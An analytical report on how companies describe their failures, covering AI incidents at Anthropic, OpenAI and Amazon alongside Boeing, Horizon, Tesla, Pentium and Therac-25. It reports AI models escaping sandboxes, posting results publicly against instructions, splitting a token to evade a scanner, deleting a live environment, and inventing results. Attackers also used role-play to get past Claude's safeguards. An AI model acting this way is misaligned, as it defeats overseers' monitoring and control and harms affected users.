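The word "identified" is fair, because Anthropic noticed the activity itself in mid-September rather than hearing about it from a victim or a journalist. Over the next ten days it banned accounts as it found them, warned affected organisations and worked with the authorities.

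Anthropic's claim to have "disrupted" the campaign is only partly fair, because detection came too late for some of the targets. The attackers targeted roughly 30 organisations and got into "a handful" of them. They copied private data, and evidence suggested that they had handed continuing access to other teams once they had the intelligence they wanted. Anthropic did not say when the campaign began, so readers cannot work out how long the company took to notice it. It did acknowledge that the attackers' role-play let them "fly under the radar for long enough to launch their campaign".

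It is also unclear whether the other targets escaped because of Anthropic's bans, their own defences or Claude's mistakes. Claude often overstated what it had found and sometimes invented results, such as passwords that did not work, so the attackers had to check everything. Anthropic called this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks, but it was also luck, because nobody designed the errors as a safeguard and a better model will probably make fewer of them.

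In the report, Anthropic also made a claim about capability, calling the degree of autonomy "unprecedented". It first wrote in the public summary that Claude had made thousands of requests per second, then corrected this a day later to thousands of requests in total, often several per second. Anthropic deserves credit for the prompt correction, but the original error made the attack sound far faster than it was, and outsiders had no logs to check it against.

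### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* introduced Claude Mythos Preview and focused mainly on its capability. The model could outdo "all but the most skilled humans" at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic did not plan to release it generally, but gave access to partners including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations, so that they could find flaws before attackers did. The model had already found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security.

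Most of the announcement concerned a hazard, but there had also been an incident during testing. According to Understanding AI's *Why Anthropic believes its latest model is too dangerous to release*, researchers asked an early version of the model to break out of its sandbox, a sealed test environment, and message a member of staff. It succeeded, then posted details of its method on public websites without being asked. According to an Anthropic footnote quoted by Futurism, the researcher learned of the escape from "an unexpected email from the model while eating a sandwich in a park".

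The model had been told to escape, so the escape is mainly evidence of capability. The public posts were a failure of control, and *Incident 1613* in the AI Incident Database covers them. Anthropic disclosed the episode in its technical documentation but left it out of the Glasswing announcement, where it would have complicated the case for trusting the company with the model.

Epoch AI, an outside research group, has since tested the capability claim. Its *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) separated two skills that Anthropic had presented together: finding a flaw and writing an exploit, the code that takes advantage of it. Epoch combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of which measured exploit writing, into one index. On that index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three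 months ahead.

The gain in finding flaws was much less clear. Serious vulnerabilities recorded by 21 notable organisations were 142% above their 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had promised partners and other participants up to $100 million in free use of the model, so they may have found more flaws because they searched more. Mythos Preview found just one minor flaw in curl, a heavily audited code library whose maintainers had reportedly already used several AI scanners. AISLE, a startup, claimed that even some small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased.

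Epoch AI concluded that Claude Mythos Preview's abilities were not just "hype", and that its advantage in finding flaws probably came from raising fewer false alarms and better judging which flaws mattered. In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the UK government's AI Security Institute also found "a step up" over earlier models. According to the journalist Tom Quinn, the institute's tests could not determine whether the model could attack well-defended systems.

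Anthropic's claim was therefore well supported for exploits but uncertain for finding flaws. Anthropic researchers Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) later wrote in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* that they had been most worried by the model's ability to turn flaws into complete attacks.

### Warning or advertisement

Anthropic said it published the espionage case to help companies, governments and researchers strengthen their defences. This is reasonable, because other attackers will probably copy the methods, possibly with other companies' models, and people cannot prepare for a technique they have never heard of. Anthropic also promised to release such reports regularly, and it published another on AI misuse in September 2026.

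The evidence that Project Glasswing helped defenders is more concrete. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that the roughly 50 initial partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and that the company was inviting about 150 more organisations. A flaw remains dangerous until somebody repairs it, so the number of repairs would be a better measure of the benefit.

Critics object that such announcements also advertise the product. In the espionage report, Anthropic argued that the abilities that made Claude useful to attackers also made it "crucial for cyber defense", advised security teams to experiment with AI, and said its own investigators had used Claude. Glasswing participants would pay $25 per million input tokens (short chunks of text) and $125 per million output tokens to use Mythos Preview once the free credits ran out.

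Marcus, in *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, quotes an expert who thought Anthropic's Mythos announcement "smells overhyped", partly because outsiders could not evaluate the model. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank, wrote in *Beyond Autonomous Attacks* that similar announcements from several AI companies had fuelled speculation. When the podcast host Rob Wiblin was accused of making too alarmist an explainer video, he replied in *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?* that he was "50/50" on the question.

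A warning that helps a company's sales can still be accurate, so readers can't judge it by the company's motive alone. It is more useful to check whether defenders can act on what the company publishes. The espionage report describes the stages of the attack and the types of tool involved, but it includes no internet addresses, file signatures or sample prompts that a security team could search for in its own records. Anthropic may have shared these details privately with the victims and industry partners it contacted.

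Project Glasswing does better on this measure. Anthropic had reported the flaws it showcased, and the software's maintainers had fixed them before the announcement. For many of the other flaws, it published a cryptographic hash, a digital fingerprint that would let it prove later what it had found without helping attackers now.

### OpenAI's paused model

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) mostly claims that the company learned from failure. It appeared on 20 July 2026, a day before OpenAI's post about an incident involving Hugging Face, which a later section covers. OpenAI had given some staff access to an unreleased model that could work alone for very long periods, but paused that access after the model misbehaved in ways the company's tests had not captured.

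In one case, OpenAI told the model to post its results from a public benchmark only to Slack, the company's internal messaging service. The benchmark's instructions were to submit results on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. The model spent about an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox and published its work on GitHub. OpenAI closed the submission quickly, but other participants had already seen it, and six later record-setting entries cited it.

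In another case, the model tried to get other systems' private solutions to a problem. A scanner blocked its first attempt because the scanner detected an access token, a string of characters that works like a password. The model then split the token into two disguised pieces and rejoined them while its program was running, so the scanner never processed the whole token.

OpenAI wrote that it could identify these problems because the deployment was "limited and monitored". The facts it gave only partly support this. It did not say who or what noticed either event, how soon, or how many similar events occurred. The sandbox failed in the first case, and in the second the scanner worked once before the model got round it. The model also wrote, in comments to the user and in its reasoning, that it was evading the scanner. This would have made the evasion easier to spot, and a later model might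 not write that it was doing so. OpenAI later added safeguards, including monitoring of whole sessions rather than single actions.

The claim to have learned is better supported. OpenAI turned the failures into new tests, trained the model to remember instructions for longer, and built a monitor that could pause a session and alert the user. When it replayed some of the situations in which the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught "considerably more" of the bad actions, though OpenAI gave no figures. It judged everything they missed to be of low severity. These replays are weaker evidence about new kinds of failure, because they used situations the company already knew about. OpenAI also reported no serious evasion in the several weeks since it had restored access, which is some evidence, though the period is short.

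One of the "low-severity" misses looks more like a near miss. The model issued a command that would have shut down every process it had permission to stop on the machine it was using, but the command timed out and never ran. OpenAI did not explain the rating. It may have rated the miss low because the damage would have stayed on one machine, but anyone who judged the action by its outcome would also have rated it low.

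OpenAI acted more cautiously than its description of the episode suggests. It stopped using the model and rebuilt the safeguards, as a company would if it thought it had been vulnerable. In public, it credited deploying models in stages with letting it fix the gaps "before expanding access". Presenting a failure as a success is therefore an unreliable sign of complacency, at least when the company also lists its failures in this much detail.

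## Blaming users, operators and outsiders

A company that cannot present a failure as a success can still blame someone else for it. It seldom has to lie, because most accidents have several causes, usually including something a user or operator did.

When a pharmacy chatbot's customer is harmed after entering their weight in pounds in a box meant for kilograms, the designer of the box and the manager who launched the product without a final check on doses could also have prevented the harm. A developer that calls this "user error" is blaming the last human action before the harm. That action looks like the obvious cause because it is recent, easy to describe and often against the instructions. But it is also the action the developer can control least, and another customer may make the same mistake.

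### Moral crumple zones

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) uses the phrase for people who take the blame when an automated system fails, although they had only limited control over it. A car's crumple zone collapses in a crash to protect the people inside, but a moral crumple zone protects the technology's reputation while the operator is blamed. The structure of the system and the way journalists cover accidents can be enough to cause this without anyone planning it.

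One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators shut off pumps that were helping to cool the reactor. Newspapers relied on press releases from the plant's managers and officials, and blamed human error. But the control room had no direct indicator for a crucial water level, and the reading that operators used instead was wrong. Managers had also known for weeks about the clogged pipe that started the accident.

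An Uber self-driving test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in March 2018. Within days, the local police chief said that Uber was probably not at fault and did not rule out charges against the safety driver, whose job was to take over in an emergency. Two months later, federal investigators reported that Uber's software had failed to recognise the pedestrian and that the car's built-in automatic braking did not work while Uber's system was driving. Prosecutors decided in 2019 not to charge Uber. The driver, who had reportedly been streaming a television show, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. Elish argues that operators in such cases get more of the blame than their control over the system justifies, not that they did nothing wrong.

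Operators do not always get the blame. In the 1980s the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave several patients massive overdoses after technicians typed commands in a particular way, yet the press blamed the computer. Elish suggests this was partly because the accidents became public nearly two years after the first overdose, by which time investigators had traced the fault to the manufacturer. The technicians also had no way to see that the machine had malfunctioned. If early accounts are more likely to blame operators, a researcher should avoid comparing one company's first-day statement with another's report a year later.

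### Where an investigation should begin

Specialists in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, have argued since the 1940s that operator error itself needs explaining. In 1947 the psychologist Paul Fitts examined 460 cases that others had classed as pilot error. According to *The New View of Human Error*, many of the pilots had confused the wing-flap handle with the landing-gear handle, and so raised the wheels just after landing. Manufacturers later gave the two handles different shapes, which made the mistake harder to make without requiring better pilots.

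The safety researcher Sidney Dekker contrasts two views of such mistakes. In the older view, the system is basically safe, and managers have to protect it from unreliable people through selection, training and discipline. In the newer view, an error is a symptom of deeper trouble in the system. In line with the newer view, the New Zealand Civil Aviation Authority tells investigators that human error is "your starting point, not your end point", and asks them to work out why the person's actions made sense at the time, given the information available.

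Taken literally, the newer view excuses designers and executives as well as pilots, since their mistakes have causes too. It is more useful for finding what to fix than for deciding who deserves punishment. A company that accepts "pilot error" as the full explanation will probably order more training and may never examine the handles.

### Boeing between two crashes

On 29 October 2018 a Boeing 737 MAX operated by Lion Air crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. A faulty sensor had repeatedly triggered MCAS, software that pushes the aircraft's nose down when it points too high. The pilots countered it more than 20 times before they lost control.

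Congressional investigators and the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) later obtained enough internal documents to compare what Boeing knew with what it said. The dates below come from the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), which Democratic staff wrote, and from a law firm's summary of the SEC's findings (Cooley PubCo, 2022).

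| Date | Inside Boeing | What Boeing told others |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2012 | In a simulator, a Boeing test pilot took over 10 seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS activation and found the result "catastrophic" | Boeing has found no record of telling the regulator |
| 2016 | Engineers asked about faulty sensor data and repeated activation, and colleagues dismissed the concerns | It asked the regulator for permission to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual, and got it |
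| 6 November 2018 | Boeing knew that the Lion Air flight had received faulty sensor data | A bulletin referred pilots to an existing procedure without naming MCAS |
| Mid-November 2018 | A safety board identified an "airplane safety issue", and engineers concluded that MCAS needed a redesign | Airlines had received a technical description of MCAS on 10 November, after many requests |
| 27 November 2018 | The chief executive had suggested cutting the planned redesign from a draft press release | The release did not mention MCAS and called the plane "as safe as any airplane that has ever flown the skies" |

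Boeing issued the press release after Indonesian investigators published their preliminary findings. According to the SEC (2022), Boeing selected facts from the findings that suggested pilot error and poor maintenance. FlightGlobal called such a detailed response unusual. A senior official at the US accident investigation agency complained to Boeing that the release was "not appropriate" because of what it stressed and left out. Boeing's share price rose 4.8% after the release.

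On the same day, Boeing officials met the American Airlines pilots' union. They argued that MCAS did not depend on a single sensor because the trained pilot was also part of the system. A union official objected that the Lion Air pilots "didn't even know the damn system was on the airplane". Boeing expected to finish a software fix in perhaps six weeks.

The Federal Aviation Administration also relied on pilots to compensate for the design. In December it estimated that, without a fix, the fleet would have more than 15 fatal crashes over about 30 years, assuming that 99 out of 100 pilots would respond correctly. It let the planes keep flying while it waited for the fix, and Boeing delivered nearly 150 more between the two crashes. On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed after MCAS again responded to false sensor data, killing all 157 people on board.

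Six weeks later, Boeing's chief executive said there had been "no surprise or gap" in certification. He already knew that an employee had written in a chat message about unknowingly lying to regulators. In 2022, Boeing paid $200 million to settle SEC charges that it had misled investors, without admitting or denying the findings.

Boeing's criticism of Lion Air had some basis. A different crew had the same problem on the same aircraft the day before and landed safely, and the final Indonesian report listed maintenance and crew actions, along with the design, among the causes. But Boeing eventually fixed the software so that MCAS activates only if two sensors agree, and only once, and pilots can always override it with the control column.

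Boeing's engineers had decided to redesign MCAS before the press release came out, so the case does not show that blaming pilots stopped the company from learning. But in the release, Boeing hid that decision from passengers and investors, some of whom might have pressed for a grounding. A company's public explanation can therefore be a warning sign even if it is a poor guide to what its engineers believe.

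### The Post Office and Horizon

The UK Post Office blamed users for much longer. In 1999 the state-owned company began installing Horizon, an accounting system supplied by Fujitsu, in its branches. When Horizon showed a shortfall, the Post Office held the sub-postmaster who managed the branch responsible. Many sub-postmasters repaid money they had not taken. Between 1999 and 2015, courts convicted more than 900 people of offences such as theft and false accounting. The Post Office itself prosecuted about 700 of them.

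The Post Office had early evidence that Horizon could fail. In 2004 an expert in a civil dispute over one branch concluded that its Horizon equipment was clearly defective, and the Post Office settled the case. In autumn 2010, Post Office and Fujitsu staff discussed a bug that had affected the accounts of about 60 branches. They warned in their notes that branches could use the news to dispute shortfalls and that it might affect court cases. That October a jury that had not heard about the bug convicted Seema Misra, a sub-postmaster, of theft, and she went to prison while pregnant.

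In July 2013 independent accountants reported faults in Horizon that had affected 76 branches. The Post Office emphasised that the accountants had not found system-wide problems. A week later, one of its barristers warned that a Fujitsu engineer who had given evidence for the prosecution had not told courts about bugs he knew of. The Post Office largely stopped such prosecutions after this, but it continued to defend Horizon in public and did not give the barrister's advice to convicted sub-postmasters until 2020.

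In December 2019 a High Court judge ruled that the first version of Horizon had not been "remotely robust". Parliament overturned most of the remaining convictions in England, Wales and Northern Ireland in 2024. The public inquiry reported in 2025 that at least 13 people may have killed themselves as a result of the scandal.

Blaming individuals helped hide the pattern. Many sub-postmasters who phoned the helpline heard that nobody else was having problems, and each conviction seemed to confirm that the Post Office's accounts were right. The Post Office acted on its explanation for years, so the explanation caused much of the harm. Boeing blamed the pilots while its engineers worked on the design.

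### Microsoft's Tay

On 23 March 2016, Microsoft released Tay, a Twitter chatbot that learned partly from its conversations. The company withdrew it within a day, after it began posting racist messages. On 25 March, the Microsoft executive Peter Lee blamed "a coordinated attack by a subset of people" who had exploited a vulnerability. He also apologised, admitted a "critical oversight" and took responsibility for not foreseeing the attack.

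People did attack Tay, but their behaviour was easy to predict. Tay would repeat messages on request, and Microsoft had released it on a site where many users enjoyed provoking people. Critics therefore blamed Microsoft for letting strangers influence a public chatbot without adequate filters.

Microsoft accidentally put Tay back online a week later and removed it after it again posted offensive messages. The company then changed the product rather than relying on users to behave, and its next English-language chatbot, Zo, avoided politics and religion. But in 2017 Zo still told a journalist that the Qur'an was very violent.

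### Tesla's drivers

Tesla's Autopilot steers and controls speed, but the driver has to supervise it. When Tesla introduced automatic steering in 2015, its chief executive, Elon Musk, said drivers had to keep their hands on the wheel and that this was "not a case of abdicating responsibility", as Elish recounts. Tesla could point to this instruction whenever a driver had not followed it.

In May 2016 a Tesla on Autopilot hit a lorry crossing a Florida highway, killing the Tesla's driver, Joshua Brown. Tesla said that neither Autopilot nor Brown had noticed the lorry's white side against the bright sky. After Walter Huang died in a Tesla crash in California in 2018, the company blamed the driver more directly, saying the crash could have happened only if Huang had not been paying attention despite several warnings.

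Federal crash investigators also criticised inattentive drivers, but asked why the car had allowed the inattention. In 2017 they concluded that Autopilot's design had let Brown rely on it too much and use it on an unsuitable road. They recommended restricting such systems to suitable roads and monitoring drivers better. In March 2019 Jeremy Banner was killed in Florida when his Tesla, also on Autopilot, drove under a crossing lorry.

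Tesla recalled about two million US cars in December 2023 to add stronger warnings, although it disagreed with the road safety regulator's analysis. The regulator later counted at least 13 fatal crashes in which "foreseeable driver misuse" apparently played a part. It then opened a new inquiry into whether the recall had worked, because cars with the update had also crashed.

In April 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla with Autopilot on when he dropped his phone, reached for it, and drove through a junction into a parked car. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and badly injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. McGee's foot was on the accelerator, which overrode the car's speed control, and he accepted responsibility. In August 2025 a Florida jury found him 67% responsible and Tesla 33%, and ordered Tesla to pay about $243 million, most of it as punishment.

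Tesla called the verdict wrong and said the case had never been about Autopilot. The jury evidently agreed that McGee was mainly at fault, but it still held Tesla partly responsible for a system that people could use as he did.

### OpenAI's defence in court

The *Raine* case shows why court filings need to be read differently from public statements. In their complaint, Adam Raine's parents anticipated two familiar explanations, calling his death "the predictable result of deliberate design choices" rather than a "glitch" or an "unforeseen edge case". Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* reports that they alleged that OpenAI's monitoring had flagged more than 200 of his mentions of suicide, and that ChatGPT had mentioned suicide 1,275 times.

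OpenAI replied in November 2025 that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had shown signs of risk for years before using it, Bloomberg reported. OpenAI also cited its terms of use, which prohibit using ChatGPT for suicide or self-harm, according to PC Gamer. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, said OpenAI was blaming a boy for using ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act", Carrier Management reported.

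All of these counts could be accurate. A chatbot can recommend a helpline a hundred times and still encourage the user in other messages. OpenAI filed the transcripts under seal, as *OpenAI claims teen circumvented safety features before suicide that ChatGPT helped plan* notes, so outsiders cannot compare the two sets of messages.

Lawyers also write this kind of document to keep every available defence open, because defendants in US civil cases generally risk losing defences they don't raise early. OpenAI's list of five overlapping kinds of improper use began with the condition "to the extent that any 'cause' can be attributed" to the event (quoted in Booth, 2025, *ChatGPT firm blames boy's suicide on 'misuse' of its technology*). This is conventional legal caution, and it is weak evidence of what OpenAI's engineers thought had gone wrong.

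In its blog post the same day, OpenAI wrote that the court needed "the full picture" and that the company's response included "difficult facts" about Adam. OpenAI had already announced parental controls, and had acknowledged in August that its safeguards could weaken in long conversations (discussed in the next section).

Press reports can also attribute a critic's words to the company. *OpenAI says teen violated TOS using ChatGPT to plan his suicide* presented Edelson's hostile phrase about how ChatGPT was programmed as a quotation from OpenAI's filing. A researcher who coded statements from news coverage would have recorded an admission that OpenAI never made.

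A lawsuit can reveal more than a blog post because opponents can demand documents and question witnesses. The litigation over Horizon did more to expose its faults than years of public argument had. A court case may therefore eventually produce good evidence about a failure even if the company's defence is a weak guide to what it believes.

### Amazon and Kiro

Amazon voluntarily made its case to the public in reply to the Financial Times. Four people familiar with the December 2025 outage had told the newspaper that engineers let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, make changes to a live system. According to *Tech giant blames 'user error, not AI error' for incident in December*, the agent decided it was best to "delete and recreate the environment". PC Gamer's *Reports claim an AWS outage last year was caused by an AI* quotes a senior employee as saying that the engineers had let the agent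 work "without intervention".

Amazon blamed "user error", meaning a badly set permission, and called the involvement of an AI tool a coincidence. That account is compatible with one that blames the agent, since somebody gave the agent too much access and the agent used that access to do something destructive. The accounts differ on which of these facts was the cause. Amazon sells the agent, Kiro, to customers, so it has a commercial reason to blame the permission.

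Amazon's account also leaves out the conditions its engineers were working under. Engadget reported that managers had set a goal for 80% of developers to use the tool each week. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* reported that the tools had the same permissions as an operator and did not need a second person's approval. Amazon made peer review compulsory only afterwards. These conditions made it easy for an engineer to set the wrong permission, much as two identical handles make it easy for a pilot to pull the wrong one.

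After later outages on Amazon's shopping site, Fortune (2026) reported that an internal document had originally listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a "trend of incidents", and that someone deleted the reference before a meeting. Amazon said that only one of the incidents involved AI tools and that none involved AI-written code. The deletion could have corrected a mistake or removed an embarrassing truth. Investigators could tell which had happened with Boeing's press release by reading the drafts and emails, but nobody has published comparable evidence of what Amazon's staff believed.

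The commentator Corey Quinn (2026), in *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)*, mocked Amazon for publishing two rebuttals in three weeks. But Amazon attributed a much larger outage in October 2025 to a bug in its own automation software, so a habit of protecting its technology does not fully explain why it blamed people in December.

### Checking who was at fault

Some users are at fault. The hackers who deceived Claude did so deliberately, and McGee should not have reached for his phone on the floor. A good test of companies' explanations should be able to confirm that a company is right to blame users in cases like these.

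Whether a company could have foreseen a misuse is often the easiest thing to check, because companies leave a record of what they expected. A ban in the terms of use, earlier complaints and internal tests can all show that the company had thought of the misuse. This evidence weakens the claim that nobody could have seen the problem coming, but it does not prove that the design was bad, since even a well-designed knife can foreseeably be used to stab someone. The company is more responsible if a practical change, such as adding a box that asks whether a weight is in pounds, would have prevented much of the harm without ruining the product.

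Counting how many other people made the same error also helps. A mistake that one user in 10,000 makes may well be careless, but if a product has 500 million users, 50,000 of them will make it, and the company can plan for that. Even when each person is at fault, the product may be contributing to the pattern. Google attributed nearly all of the accidents its self-driving cars had between 2015 and 2017 to human drivers. Elish noticed that a surprising number of those drivers had hit the cars from behind, possibly because the cars drove more cautiously than people expected. Companies usually have the data to check for such patterns, and the Post Office case shows what can happen when they treat each error separately.

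A company that changes its design after blaming a user shows that it can do something about the problem. Treating the change as an admission of fault would be wrong and would discourage repairs. The change is most informative when it addresses a cause that the company denied or left out. Boeing's comparison of two sensors clearly addresses such a cause. Amazon's peer review fits either explanation, since a second engineer might catch a bad permission or a bad decision by the agent.

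## Calling a failure rare

A company that calls its failure an edge case is often right, but a rare failure can still happen hundreds of times a day if enough people use the product.

### From rates to numbers of failures

The expected number of failures is the failure rate multiplied by the number of uses. In May 2024, after complaints about the AI-written summaries in Google's search results, the company's *AI Overviews* reported that summaries contained harmful, obscene or otherwise prohibited material for less than one in every 7 million unique queries that produced a summary. Google did not say how many queries that was. If it was a billion a day, a rate of one in 7 million would mean about 143 prohibited summaries a day, or 52,000 a year.

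OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT users in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. OpenAI called such conversations "extremely rare". ChatGPT had roughly 800 million weekly users at the time, so the rate implies 1.2 million people a week, as The Decoder calculated in *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations*.

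These people are in apparent distress, and ChatGPT may have answered most of them well. If it answered a hypothetical 1% of them badly, that would be 12,000 people a week. OpenAI's newest model met the company's standards in 91% of its test conversations about suicide and self-harm. The 9% failure rate can't be applied to ordinary use, because OpenAI chose hard conversations for the test and warned that the error rates were not representative.

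A system that passes every test can still fail in use. If each use fails independently with probability *p*, the chance that *n* tests all pass is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Statisticians commonly set this chance at 5% and solve for *p* to find the highest failure rate still reasonably compatible with a clean record. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for small *p* the logarithm of (1 − *p*) is about −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*, a result known as the rule of three.

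A developer that runs 10,000 tests without a failure can rule out, with 95% confidence, only failure rates above about 3 in 10,000. At a million uses a day, that rate would produce 300 failures daily. To show by testing alone that a failure is rarer than one in 7 million, a developer would need about 21 million tests without a failure, all typical of real use. So developers often discover rare failures only after launch. Google had tested its summaries extensively, but wrote that "there’s nothing quite like having millions of people using the feature".

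### What to divide by

The same failures can look rare or common depending on the denominator. Suppose the pharmacy chatbot gives 100 dangerous answers in a week, each to a different customer.

| What the developer counts | Number in the week | Reported rate |
|---|---|---|
| Messages | 10 million | 1 in 100,000 |
| Sessions | 2 million | 1 in 20,000 |
| Users | 1 million | 1 in 10,000 |
| Users who asked about a dose | 50,000 | 1 in 500 |
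| Hours | 168 | One every 100 minutes |

Every row is accurate, but a customer who wants to ask about a dose needs the fourth row. OpenAI's figures on suicide were 0.15% of weekly users and 0.05% of messages. The message figure makes the problem look a third as common, even though it also includes implicit signs of suicidal thoughts, which the user figure leaves out.

An average failure rate can also hide a group of people for whom failure is common. Suppose a chatbot has a million chats a day, 99% of them short and 1% long, and it fails in 1 in 100,000 short chats and 1 in 100 long ones. It then fails about 110 times a day, and the developer can truthfully report a rate of about 1 in 9,000. But more than 90% of the failures happen in long chats, and a person who has one long chat a day has about a 26% chance of at least one failure within a month.

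### The Pentium division bug

In 1994 two large companies disagreed by a factor of about 400,000 over how rare the same fault was. Intel's Pentium processor sped up division by looking up intermediate results in a table with 2,048 entries. Five entries that should have contained 2 contained 0, so a few divisions came out slightly wrong. Intel blamed a faulty script. *Intel's $475 million error* (2024) reconstructed the table by examining a chip under a microscope. It found 16 missing entries, 11 of them harmless, and traced them to a mathematical mistake.

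Intel found the fault in its own tests in the middle of 1994, considered it trivial and quietly corrected the design. That October a mathematics professor named Nicely noticed wrong results in his work on prime numbers. Intel's support staff brushed him off, so he emailed computer magazines and other contacts, and the story spread.

Intel estimated that an average spreadsheet user would meet the error once in 27,000 years. IBM, which sold computers containing the chip, stopped shipping them on 12 December and published its own estimate of one error every 24 days (IBM Research, 1994).

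| | Intel | IBM | IBM's figure is worse by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of error per division | 1 in 9 billion | 1 in 100 million | 90 times |
| Divisions per user per day | 1,000 | 4.2 million | 4,200 times |
| Time between errors | 27,000 years | 24 days | About 400,000 times |

IBM had good reason to estimate a higher error rate than Intel did. Intel had assumed that all pairs of numbers were equally likely, but computers store most decimals only approximately. When a computer subtracts 1.1 from 4.1, the result can be slightly less than 3, and divisors just below 3 are among those most likely to trigger the fault. The Stanford computer scientist Vaughan Pratt, who called such numbers "bruised integers", calculated that the error rate could be anywhere from one in 40 billion to one in a few thousand, according to Stanford University News Service's *Error rate of Pentium bug varies widely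 with application*.

Most of the gap, however, came from the number of divisions, and IBM's case was weak on that point. IBM assumed that a user's spreadsheet performed about 5,000 divisions a second for 15 minutes a day. Gwennap, in *How Bad Is the Pentium FPU Bug?*, objected that a recalculation mostly repeats the same divisions, which cannot produce a new error unless the data change. Gwennap also noted that IBM sold rival processors, and judged Intel's estimate reasonable for typical users. But engineers could perform up to 100 million divisions a day, enough for an error about every three months, and a few mathematicians might see one daily.

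Both companies calculated the error rate for a single user. Gwennap estimated that Intel had shipped 4 to 5 million flawed chips. Even at Intel's rate, these chips together would have produced roughly 150 to 185 wrong answers a year, though most of the errors would have been too small for anyone to notice.

Intel checked its estimate of how rare the Pentium bug's errors were on 510 spreadsheets from its own departments and said the results confirmed it. Halfhill (1995) replied in *The Truth Behind the Pentium Bug* that only an independent study of many companies' spreadsheets could settle the question, and he doubted that anyone would finish one while it still mattered.

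At first Intel replaced chips only for customers who could convince it that they needed the accuracy. A week after IBM's announcement, Intel offered a new chip to anyone who asked. Its chief executive, Andrew Grove, apologised for a policy that had seemed "arrogant and uncaring" to some people, but Intel still maintained that most users did not need a replacement. The episode cost the company $475 million.

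By April 1995 only 1% to 3% of consumers had taken up the offer, according to Hill's *Computers* (1995), a Wall Street Journal article. Most of the others apparently agreed with Grove or did not want the trouble of opening their computers. People had objected to Intel deciding for them, after months of silence, whether the error mattered. Microprocessor Report's *Intel's Handling of Bug Is Real Problem* suggested that users might have accepted Intel's analysis more readily if the company had reported the bug openly. Intel later began publishing the Pentium's list of known faults.

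### The Therac-25

Intel's estimate was at least defensible for ordinary users, but Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), the state-owned maker of the Therac-25 radiation machine, had almost no basis for its claims. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reconstructs what the company told hospitals about six massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987, when only 11 of the machines were in use.

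In a 1983 safety analysis of the Therac-25, AECL put the probability that the computer would select the wrong beam energy at one in 100 billion. It did not justify the number, and it explicitly left software errors out of the analysis. The machine relied on software for several checks that earlier models had performed with independent hardware.

In July 1985 a patient in Hamilton, Ontario, received an estimated 13,000 to 17,000 rads of radiation; a typical treatment was about 200. AECL could not reproduce the malfunction. It suspected a small switch, redesigned the way the machine sensed the position of its turntable, and told hospitals that the change had improved safety by "at least five orders of magnitude", a factor of 100,000. AECL admitted in its report to the US regulator that it could not be sure what had caused the accident.

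Hospitals had used the machine since 1983, and two overdoses are known from before the modification. Another happened three months after it, in Yakima, Washington, on a machine that had already been modified. If AECL's claim had been right, that overdose would not have been expected for roughly 100,000 years.

The claim then made the new accident harder to recognise. AECL wrote to the Yakima hospital that no malfunction of the Therac-25 could have caused the patient's burns, and that there had apparently been no similar cases. The hospital's physicist later explained that, because of the improvement AECL had promised, staff had not believed the patient had received an overdose.

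In March 1986 a machine in Tyler, Texas, overdosed another patient. Leveson and Turner report that an AECL engineer again called an overdose impossible and that the company suggested an electrical fault. The hospital found none and resumed treatment on 7 April. Four days later the machine overdosed a second patient, and both men died of their injuries.

The hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, worked with the machine's operator until they could produce the malfunction at will. It occurred when someone corrected the treatment settings quickly. Operators often typed "x" for X-rays when they wanted "e" for electrons, because most treatments used X-rays. With practice they became very fast at fixing this mistake, so quick corrections were normal for experienced operators, though unusual for beginners. AECL's engineer could not reproduce the fault until Hager told him to type faster.

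After another overdose at Yakima in January 1987, AECL announced a hardware circuit that would shut off the beam after one excessive pulse, whatever the software did. The circuit protected patients from software faults nobody had yet found, without anyone having to estimate how rare those faults were.

### Bing's long chats

AI developers have called the conditions for a failure rare when their own products encouraged those conditions. In February 2023 Microsoft let selected users try a chatbot in its Bing search engine. A week later, Microsoft acknowledged in *The new Bing & Edge* that in sessions of 15 or more questions the chatbot could become repetitive, or be provoked into replies outside its "designed tone". It said the problem with tone took a lot of prompting, "so most of you won’t run into it".

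Long chats were uncommon, but Microsoft must have seen a great many of them. It soon disclosed that about 1% of chats had 50 or more messages. Even if half of those messages were Bing's replies, at least that share of chats had passed the 15-question mark. In its first post, Microsoft had also thanked testers for two-hour sessions and welcomed the use of the chatbot for "social entertainment".

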